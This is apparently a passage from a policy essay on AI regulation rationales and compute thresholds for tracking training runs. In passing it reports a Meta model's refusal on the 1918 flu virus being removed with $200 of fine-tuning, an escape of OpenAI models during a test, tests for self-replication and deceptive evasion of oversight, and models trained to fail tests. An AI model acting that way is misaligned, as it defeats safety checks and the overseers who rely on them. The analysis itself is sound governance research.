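Wang's essay ends with the thought that we should fear the person who has a motive to use the tool. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, starts from almost the same thought but reaches the opposite conclusion. Nielsen argues that superintelligent AI would give people enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, so it could threaten humanity even if it never disobeyed anyone. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

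Wang answers that governments have had nuclear weapons for decades without destroying the world, which suggests that they think ahead. This is some evidence about governments but little about small groups, which never had nuclear weapons and might acquire something comparable if Nielsen is right.

### What legal scholars consider new

Scherer's list of what is new about AI starts with autonomy and the unexpected behaviour that comes with it. C-Path, a program for studying breast cancer, found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells did, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Designers want unexpected results like this, but a system that keeps learning after its sale might also injure someone. A court might then treat what the system learned as a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the designer of liability, and the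 victim could be left without compensation.

Autonomy also makes AI systems harder to control. Scherer distinguishes a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from a loss of general control, when nobody can. The existential-risk argument concerns only the loss of general control.

The other novelties concern how people develop AI. Developers can work without visible facilities and from different countries, and they can combine parts that strangers wrote for other purposes. On one day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, and some of their profiles didn't say where they lived. The finished product may also be opaque, unlike a car, whose makers and mechanics understand how its roughly 30,000 parts fit together.

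Some of this is now out of date. Nobody trains a leading model in a garage, and Scherer correctly expected large companies to dominate. But adapting a finished model is still cheap. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes a Meta model that cost an estimated $5 million to train and refused to help release the 1918 influenza virus. It complied after researchers spent about $200 on further training.

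*We, the Robots?* (Chesterman, 2021) gives a shorter list: speed, autonomy and opacity. The book also separates three kinds of objection to handing a task to a machine. The machine may be dangerous, the task may be one that no machine should perform, such as deciding to kill, or a public authority may lack legitimacy when an algorithm makes its decisions. All three rationales for regulation are mostly about danger. A program that sentenced offenders more consistently than judges might reduce harm, but people could still reasonably object that nobody had authorised it to pass sentence.

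Arbel and colleagues add that models acquire abilities nobody taught them. ChatGPT's developers trained it on language, for example, and it turned out to play decent chess. They argue that lawmakers should therefore regulate AI as a technology, from research onwards, as well as regulating particular uses. They call this systemic regulation and give four reasons:

- Many risks are inherent in the technology, so fixing one product or banning one use won't remove them.
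- One system of approval would cost less than a separate law for each risk, and leave fewer gaps.
- Developers can't ensure that people use a general system only as intended.
- New harms will appear that no specific law anticipated.

The third reason is the most convincing, since users have repeatedly connected released models to tools the models' developers never planned for. Arbel and colleagues go too far in the first reason when they say that sorting people by historical data inherently leads to discrimination, since a company can test a hiring program for bias and often reduce it.

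The fourth reason fits poorly with their proposal that regulators approve new systems before release. A regulator can test only for harms that somebody has thought of. Unforeseen harms mostly show up later, so catching them requires monitoring after release.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of this kind. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An event triggers the duty, so legislators didn't have to predict its cause. But LawAI warns that the duty depends on the definition of a serious incident, whose scope is uncertain. The duty also applies only to providers of the most capable models, so it would miss many of the everyday mistakes that worry Wang.

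### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with everyone discussed so far about how special AI is. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. A year later, Thompson (2026) still treated the disagreement over their thesis as fundamental in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

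Before a new AI ability affects society, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change. Each stage takes time and gives governments a chance to intervene. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The argument doesn't depend on progress slowing down, so a much more capable model would not refute it.

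They expect the same process to catch a badly designed machine. A robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements all but ruled out an impact. The astronomers had time to wait because the possible impact was seven years away, but waiting for more evidence about AI is safe only if that evidence comes before the danger.

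Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. They sort the measures into four groups. The first three protect institutions such as the free press, build expertise and transparency, and add safeguards that help however AI develops, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection. The fourth, which includes openly published models and competition among developers, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

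They reject "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI. If most products run on a few companies' models, one flaw affects all of them, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Windows. They also think cheaper training will make such limits increasingly hard to enforce.

The breakout at OpenAI is a problem for this view because it shows that at least one kind of harm can arise before deployment. A supporter could reply that the failure was limited and that developers will learn from it, which is how normal technologies improve. That is fair, but it means governments also have to monitor what happens inside the laboratories.

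*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Perhaps it could, but legislators cannot draft a provision from that question.

The theory of slow adoption also fits institutions better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most programs for predicting people's behaviour, such as those used in criminal justice and insurance, still rely on decades-old statistics, partly because complicated models are hard to test. A hospital may spend years choosing a diagnostic system, but its doctors can already ask a chatbot about a patient without a committee's approval. The hidden mistakes Wang describes could therefore spread quickly even if Narayanan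 and Kapoor are right that official adoption is slow.

### Whether "AI" is too vague a target for law

Another objection is that a law can't regulate AI because nobody can define it. Scherer notes that the leading textbook gives eight definitions. If AI is a machine that pursues goals, a simple stamping machine might qualify, since its goal is to stamp. If AI is a machine that acts rationally, a harmless chess program qualifies, but a dangerous, erratic one may not. The meaning also shifts over time. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term, complained that as soon as something works, people stop calling it AI.

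In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Konstantine Arkoudas asks why regulators give so much more attention to AI than to ordinary software, whose failures do more damage. One explanation he considers is that a law on all software would be hopelessly broad because programs differ so much in purpose, lifespan and importance, but AI programs differ in the same ways.

Even a good definition of AI might cover systems that need different rules. Jennifer Wang and Barocas (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that policymakers designed many of their regulatory tools for predictive AI, such as programs that score people, and now apply them to generative AI, which produces text or images. Some of the assumptions behind those tools no longer hold. For example, an auditor can compare how often a hiring program selects men and women, but a chatbot that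 answers millions of unrelated questions has no selection rate.

Scherer replies that courts handle imprecise terms all the time, and that almost any legal definition covers somewhat too much or too little. This is a good answer where the duty is light, because a company loses little if a court wrongly counts its program as AI, but it is less reassuring where the company would need a licence.

Few of the provisions described so far rely on the word "AI" alone. Most also specify a use, a sum of money or an amount of computation, which largely determines what they cover. The vagueness objection is therefore strongest against a general law on AI as a technology, the kind that Arbel and colleagues favour, and weak against a rule on software used to decide who gets a mortgage.

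Narrower categories can also be badly drawn. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that calling all of insurance or hiring "high-risk" puts a program that rejects claims in the same category as one that reads scanned forms. It is better to specify the task, as Colorado does by asking whether the program's output materially influenced the decision.

### Which features each rationale relies on

The scholars' lists overlap enough to test Wang's criticism. The table compares six features of AI with the three rationales in their best-known forms. "Relies" means the argument would lose much of its force without the feature. For each feature, the last column gives one provision for the rationales that neglect it.

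| Feature | Mass destruction | Societal disruption | Existential risk | Provision for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Partly | Ignores | Relies | Warnings when users ask a general chatbot to help with a hiring or medical decision |
| Autonomy | Ignores | Ignores | Relies | Strict liability for uncertified systems |
| Opacity | Ignores | Relies | Relies | Repeated safety tests after release |
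| Speed | Ignores | Ignores | Partly | Automatic pauses, as on stock exchanges |
| Cheap copying | Relies | Partly | Relies | Defect notices to every customer |
| Wide diffusion | Relies | Partly | Ignores | A duty on professionals to check AI output and report failures |

Of the three rationales, existential risk relies on the most new features of AI, although Wang takes it least seriously. A system that nobody understands, that acts on its own and that can copy itself would be unlike any earlier machine. The mass-destruction rationale depends much more on human attackers, and would still hold even if AI never acted without instructions.

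The proposed warnings are weak because people get used to them. They still suit a general chatbot better than refusals do, because a refusal would block many honest users when a warning would only delay them by a few seconds.

The liability rule is Scherer's own proposal. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would have to compensate victims even if they had been careful. A company could no longer escape liability by arguing that the system had learned its bad behaviour after the sale.

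Stock exchanges show how to deal with speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another and share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with stricter circuit breakers. US exchanges now stop all trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the trading day is nearly over. A fall in prices triggers the halt, so nobody has to know what the programs were doing. This would be hard to copy for hiring or medicine, where no single number shows within minutes that something has gone wrong.

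Arbel and colleagues argue for repeating tests because researchers keep discovering new abilities in models that are already public. Defect notices would work like car recalls. If a developer learned that its hiring program penalised career gaps, it would have to tell every employer that had bought the program, so that a complaint at one company would help applicants at others.

Courts already enforce part of the last provision. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited invented cases, using rules that long predate chatbots. But in that case the opposing lawyers had looked up the citations and couldn't find them, whereas a parent who follows a chatbot's bad advice has no opponent to check it and no professional duty to check it themselves.

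### Whether a rationale has to capture what is new

A rationale may justify a rule even if it ignores a new feature of AI. Speed limits make sense because cars kill people, regardless of how cars differ from horses. Legislators need a harm, a trigger they can define and a duty that reduces the harm at a reasonable cost, and none of these has to be new.

A small addition to an old danger can also matter a lot. Suppose that the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people is 0.1%, and that AI raises it to 0.11%. Wang could fairly call this incremental, but it would mean 100 more expected deaths a year. The numbers are invented, and the real increase might be zero or far larger.

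Novelty matters more when lawmakers are deciding whether AI needs a special law. If a scam works the same way with or without a chatbot, a fraud statute should treat both cases alike. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to biological weapons and see little reason to call bioterrorism an AI risk. Their argument supports the DNA-screening rules more than it supports limits on models. Wang's criticism is therefore most useful as a reason to prefer rules that would work without mentioning AI, where such rules exist.

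Accidental misuse by ignorant users is only part of the problem. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made. The hospitals had bought a professional product for its intended purpose, and an independent test on their own patients would have helped them more than a lesson in the limits of AI.

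### Harms from competition and structure

Wang's division into malice and accident also leaves out harms that nobody intends and no mistake causes. In the flash crash, for example, each trading program could have worked as its owner wanted. *TASRA* treats unanticipated interactions among many AI systems as a separate source of risk. Job loss doesn't fit Wang's division either, because an employer who automates a department does so on purpose, means no harm and may be right about the savings.

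Competition can produce such harms when care costs money and customers can't see which companies have been careful. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two industries. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. People can see a crash and know whose car it was. On social media, TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms do, and companies don't lose customers over harm that nobody can trace to them.

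A rule that binds every company in an industry deals with competitive pressure better than a rule about intentions or mistakes, because careful companies no longer lose business to careless ones. Aviation regulators, for example, hold AI to the safety standards that already apply to aircraft. Regulators need to be able to measure the harm that such a rule addresses, so in an industry like social media the first step may be to require companies to share their data with researchers.

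Concentration of power is harder to deal with. If a few companies supply the models that everyone else depends on, they can raise prices, favour their own products and influence what people read, without malice or error. The usual remedies are competition law and support for new developers, including those that publish their model weights. But these remedies give more people access to powerful models, while the mass-destruction and existential-risk rationales mostly support reducing access.

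## Training-run tracking and whether computation is a sound trigger

James Wang attributes the rules that track large training runs to the fear of mass destruction. The first such rule was in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Its threshold of 10^26 operations has persisted since the revocation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier-AI laws, describes the high thresholds in later US bills as inspired by the order.

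### What Executive Order 14110 contained

The order's opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation and displaced workers before it mentions national security. Its main parts served different rationales.

| Part | What it told agencies to do | Rationale it mainly served |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a) and (b) | Make companies report on the largest models and computing clusters | Mass destruction and existential risk |
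| 4.2(c) and (d) | Propose rules for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Mass destruction |
| 4.3 | Assess the danger to critical infrastructure, and test AI for repairing government software | Mass destruction |
| 4.4 | Study AI's effect on CBRN threats, and set up screening of DNA orders | Mass destruction |
| 4.5 | Find ways to label AI-made content and prevent AI-made child sexual abuse material | Societal disruption |
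| 4.6 | Consult the public on models with published weights | Mass destruction |
| 5 | Attract foreign AI experts and promote competition | None of the three |
| 6 | Study job loss and write best practices for employers | Societal disruption |
| 7 | Coordinate civil-rights enforcement, and review AI in criminal justice and public benefits | Societal disruption |

The parts on workers and civil rights mostly told federal agencies to write reports and guidance. Section 4.2 went further and put a duty on the companies that develop AI. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The company had to tell the government about:

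- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to find harmful abilities and flaws, and what it had done about them.

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

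Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The power to demand information for defence can support a duty to report on dangerous models, but it would be a stretch to use it to tell employers how to test hiring software. This may partly explain why the order's binding duty concerned security, even though its opening paragraph put social harms first.

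The duty also required companies only to report information. A company could have released a model that had failed every test, as long as it reported the results.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. The government published none of the reports, so it is hard to say how much it learned from them.

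Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to use more than 10^26 operations. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after the revocation, so no released model is known to have crossed the general threshold while the order was in force, although companies also had to report planned training. At least one model exceeded the lower threshold for biological models. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, used about 10^24 operations.

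### Which rationale the tracking served

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could be used in a wide range of contexts and performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

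Wang's account fits the weapons and hacking examples well, but the third example, loss of control, belongs to the existential-risk rationale. The list of tests is similarly mixed. Until NIST wrote its guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking, the use of software or tools to influence events, and the "possibility for self-replication or propagation". Tests for self-replication mainly support the existential-risk rationale, because a terrorist has little need for a model that copies itself, but such copying is a major concern for people who fear losing control of a model.

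The tracking therefore served both rationales, though more of its details concerned attackers. For example, the rules on protecting model weights mostly addressed theft by foreign governments.

The definition described what a model could do, but agencies needed a number to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Secretary chose other criteria, the order used three thresholds:

- 10^26 operations for models in general;
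- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- 10^20 operations a second for a cluster in a single data centre with very fast internal connections.

The general threshold covered a much narrower range of models than the definition did. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments of text, could have met the definition if it had dangerous abilities. Its training would have used about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1/55 of the number that triggered a report.

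### How to calculate training compute

The earlier estimate for the CV-scoring program, six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text), works for most language models. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

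6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That total is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and just over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The parameter and token counts are close to those of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Doubling both quadruples the total to 1.4 × 10^26, so a single generation of growth can take a model past the American threshold.

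Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than eleven times as many.

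The cluster threshold instead measures speed. It equals the combined speed of the hundred thousand chips in the earlier example, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Real clusters lose time moving data, and at 40% efficiency the same run would take 29 days.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates the cost of a training run at each threshold in 2024 prices. Clark assumes Nvidia H100 chips at 40% efficiency and $2 an hour, which gives about $7 million for the EU threshold and $70 million for the American one. Adding 50% for failed runs brings these to roughly $10 million and $104 million. Few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent $10 million, so Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate more companies than it expected.

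Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which computation counts. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes all computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating artificial training data. Most published estimates count only pre-training, the first and largest stage. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 afterwards would exceed the American threshold only if both were counted.

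Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, prefer to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the computation and had added at most 14% for any large model they knew of. That argument is now much weaker, because leaving out later stages would miss a large part of the computation. In 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 to reason with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the scale of pre-training.

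### The EU's lower threshold

Above 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider can present evidence that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. American state laws have no equivalent power, according to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents, test the model and protect it against theft.

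The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team for judging whether the world's strongest models are safe, so the EU depends heavily on a threshold that picks out the models that need evaluating.

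### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, but would base a developer's obligations on test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Matteo Pistillo and co-authors, takes the same position. Both start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting unseen text fall at a regular rate as developers use more computation, data and parameters. Models that predict better also tend to be better at practical tasks, including dangerous ones, and more people rely on them.

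The link between training computation and any particular ability is much weaker. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth.

The jumps may still matter, because a modest improvement in each step of a procedure can make the whole far more likely to work. Suppose a novice needs correct advice on each of 20 laboratory steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets all 20 right about 12% of the time. At 99% a step, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time. Legislators cannot tell from a compute total when a model will become that reliable, which is a good reason to test models that cross the threshold.

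The practical advantages of using computation as a trigger are easier to establish. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead, so it can estimate the total computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The calculation takes little work. Training also costs more as computation increases, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

Evading the threshold is also difficult. A developer that reduces its training compute to stay below it usually gets a weaker model, at least if it keeps the same methods. A developer that lies about the total can't easily hide the chips, and a cloud company can confirm how much computing power it sold without learning anything about the model. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to confirm its total, a problem that the executive order's duty to report clusters helped to address.

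Its rule for foreign cloud customers was easier to avoid. The interim definition covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre. A customer could have avoided being reported by splitting the run between two slower clusters, though this makes training harder. The rule for American developers had no cluster condition.

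In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds but accept that companies need a clear rule. They think a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers too unsure whether the law applied to them. A compute threshold gives developers more certainty than a definition like the executive order's, under which a developer might not know that its model was "dual-use" until after training it.

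### More efficient training and distillation

The main technical objection to using computation as a trigger is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

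At the slowest rate, 3 times a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below the EU threshold. The Closing Window warns that regulating through compute would probably fail if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A gaming computer that performs 10^14 operations a second performs about 3 × 10^21 in a year. The computation needed for an ability that now takes 10^26 operations would fall to that amount in a little over nine years at the slowest rate, and in about two and a half at the fastest, 60 times a year. The fastest rate seems unlikely to continue that long, but even the slowest would soon make a fixed threshold outdated.

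*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose as a filter, which can be imperfect if regulators keep adjusting it. Their reply depends on the government making those adjustments. The executive order told the Commerce Secretary to update its criteria regularly, whereas a number in a statute may remain unchanged until legislators find time to amend it.

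Distillation makes the problem worse because a developer can copy some of a large model's abilities without repeating its training. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, addressed this by also covering models distilled from a covered model. California's SB 53 has no such rule. New York's approach is sensible but harder to enforce, because a regulator can't tell from the number of chips which model's answers were used in training.

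Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below the threshold and sell models that are more biased and error-prone. This seems unlikely where the law requires little more than a report, since a company that has spent nearly $100 million on a model has a strong reason to finish it. The EU's heavier duties might tempt a small developer to stop training if its model is close to the 10^25 threshold.

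### Computation at the time of use

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers, known as inference. A developer can get better answers from a model by having it reason at length first, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in one that uses more computation at inference. It finds that every existing regime bases its triggers on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference.

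Repeated attempts help more when the user can recognise success. Suppose a model can break into a certain computer on 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of a hundred will succeed, and the attacker knows at once which one did. A novice with a hundred different sets of instructions for growing a virus would have to try them in a laboratory to find the right one. Repeated inference therefore weakens compute thresholds more for hacking than for biological weapons.

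Inference scaling also has limits. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), points out that a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, because performance levels off until researchers find better methods. Ord still thinks inference scaling threatens the whole approach of using training compute as a regulatory trigger.

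The obvious repair is to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms as a rough measure of ability:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the two weights, a and b, are equal, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 100 times the usual inference scores the same as one trained with 10^26 and given the usual amount. This matches the example in *Beyond Training*. But nobody has established the right weights, and they probably differ between tasks.

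A combined measure of training and inference compute would be harder to apply in law than to calculate. A developer knows how much compute it used in training, but its customers decide how long the model runs on a problem. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another, so the law would have to regulate how people use a model as well as how a company built it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to use a lot of inference. That would be easier to apply because it still depends on how the developer trained the model.

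The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing much faster than its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that agent capacity had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6.

### Small models with special abilities

A small model can also be dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models could pose as much risk as the large ones the bill covered. MegaSyn, the drug-design program that produced thousands of toxic molecules on an old laptop, supports his point.

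Lower thresholds for biological models are a partial answer. The executive order set its biological threshold a thousand times lower than its general one. A US Treasury rule on American investment in Chinese AI, in effect since January 2025, prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that American and European regulators chose different numbers without explaining why. The biological thresholds have the same problem, since those in the two American rules, written about a year apart, differ by a factor of ten.

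Neither biological threshold would cover a model trained on chemical structures instead of DNA. Regulators could keep adding categories, but when models are small enough to run on a laptop, checking orders for DNA and chemicals is more practical than finding everyone who trains one.

### How many models cross each threshold

Forecasters expect the thresholds to cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would have crossed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would have crossed 10^26. Epoch AI's forecasts for 10^26 are similar.

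| Epoch AI scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These forecasts are difficult to check against 2026 because Epoch AI's published list of models stops in mid-2025. It has 33 models above 10^25, two of which Epoch puts above 10^26, and Sexton's memo of May 2026 still relied on those figures. The 33 models came from twelve organisations, including the oil company Saudi Aramco and the French developer Mistral, so Clark seems to have been right that the EU threshold would reach well beyond a few large American companies.

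Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates some totals from benchmark scores. In its own checks, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude Opus 4, one of the two models above the 10^26 threshold, has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and could easily be below it. Training compute is therefore easy to measure for a developer, or for a regulator who can demand the records, but much harder for everyone else.

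Spending suggests that at least the leading companies can exceed 10^26 operations in a training run whenever they like. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Clark's prices, that would pay for almost a hundred training runs of 10^26, although much of the money goes on serving customers and experiments. However, the median forecast assumes that the largest training runs grow 4.6 times a year, while the power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The largest runs would have to use a rising share of the world's chips, which is possible but can't continue indefinitely.

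Forecasters have been slightly early before. Epoch AI projected that the top models would pass 10^26 operations in 2024 if growth continued, but Grok-3 did so only in February 2025.

If the forecasts are even moderately accurate, the EU will have a staffing problem. If a thorough review took one person a year (an invented figure), the EU's 36 evaluators would need more than five years to review 200 models above the threshold once each. The EU could hire more people, raise the threshold, or review most models superficially.

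Kumar and Manning found that the number of covered models would stay steadier if the threshold moved with the largest training run so far. They expect that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer could then fall outside the law merely because a rival had completed a larger training run, even though the developer's own model was just as dangerous as before.

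### Which trigger suits which rationale

Whether that matters depends on the rationale. Heim and Koessler list reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold over time. Most of the disagreement arises because people fear different harms.

Under the mass-destruction rationale, the danger is a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus. If the first model with that ability is trained with 10^26 operations, the American threshold covers it. Two years later, at the slowest rate of progress in The Closing Window, a developer could produce the same ability with only about 10^25. The threshold would have to fall to cover these later models, and it would then also cover many harmless ones.

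Published weights leave even less time. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights trailed the leading closed ones in hacking ability by only six or seven months. For this rationale, a compute threshold can help the government anticipate that a dangerous ability may be coming and give hospitals and software companies some time to prepare, but it can do little to contain the ability afterwards.

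The existential-risk rationale fits a computation trigger better. It mostly concerns the most capable systems, which still tend to need the most computation, and it calls for rules that apply before a developer finishes training. A moving threshold suits it well, since someone who fears that a new model will escape human control has less reason to worry about one that millions of people have used for two years. But efficient methods or heavy inference could produce a dangerous system below any threshold. The law would also have to cover internal use, as the escape of OpenAI's models during a test showed.

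For societal disruption, compute is a poor trigger because it misses small programs such as the CV scorer. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users are a limited exception, because their mistakes and biases spread widely. The EU's list of systemic risks includes large-scale manipulation, which such a chatbot could carry out. But the number of users measures a chatbot's reach directly. The Commission's research centre published a study of reach as a criterion in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

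| Trigger | When a regulator can apply it | How it fails | Rationale it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient methods, distillation and inference get around it | Existential risk |
| Capability tests | Mostly after training | Tests miss abilities, or a developer trains a model to fail | Mass destruction |
| Company spending | Each year, from the accounts | Small firms can copy large models | Existential risk |
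| Number of users | After release | It ignores models kept for internal use | Societal disruption |
| Use in important decisions | When someone uses the system | People may not disclose the use | Societal disruption |

Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger that the mass-destruction argument is about. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and CSIS reports that this led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Officials were reacting to what the model could do, and the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is also based on capability. Sexton also wants definitions based on capability, with a federal body able to revise them.

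But a test needs a finished or nearly finished model, and somebody has to decide which models to test. Testing every small model would mostly be wasted effort. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide which need stronger safeguards. A regulator should also be able to call in a smaller model when there is evidence that it poses a risk, as the Commission can.

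Ball and Ramakrishnan propose company spending as the trigger. This is a useful addition, but it can take longer than a computation trigger to cover a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, the year of Biden's order, so a rule that began at $1 billion of such spending would have left it out.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to assess by 1 January 2027 whether the definition of a frontier model still reflects the technology. Raising the computing threshold in that definition would keep the law focused on the newest systems, as people who fear a loss of control want. It would also exempt older models that could still help an attacker, so the state would need a test of dangerous abilities before it could safely raise the threshold.

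## Which harms the laws on catastrophic risk cover

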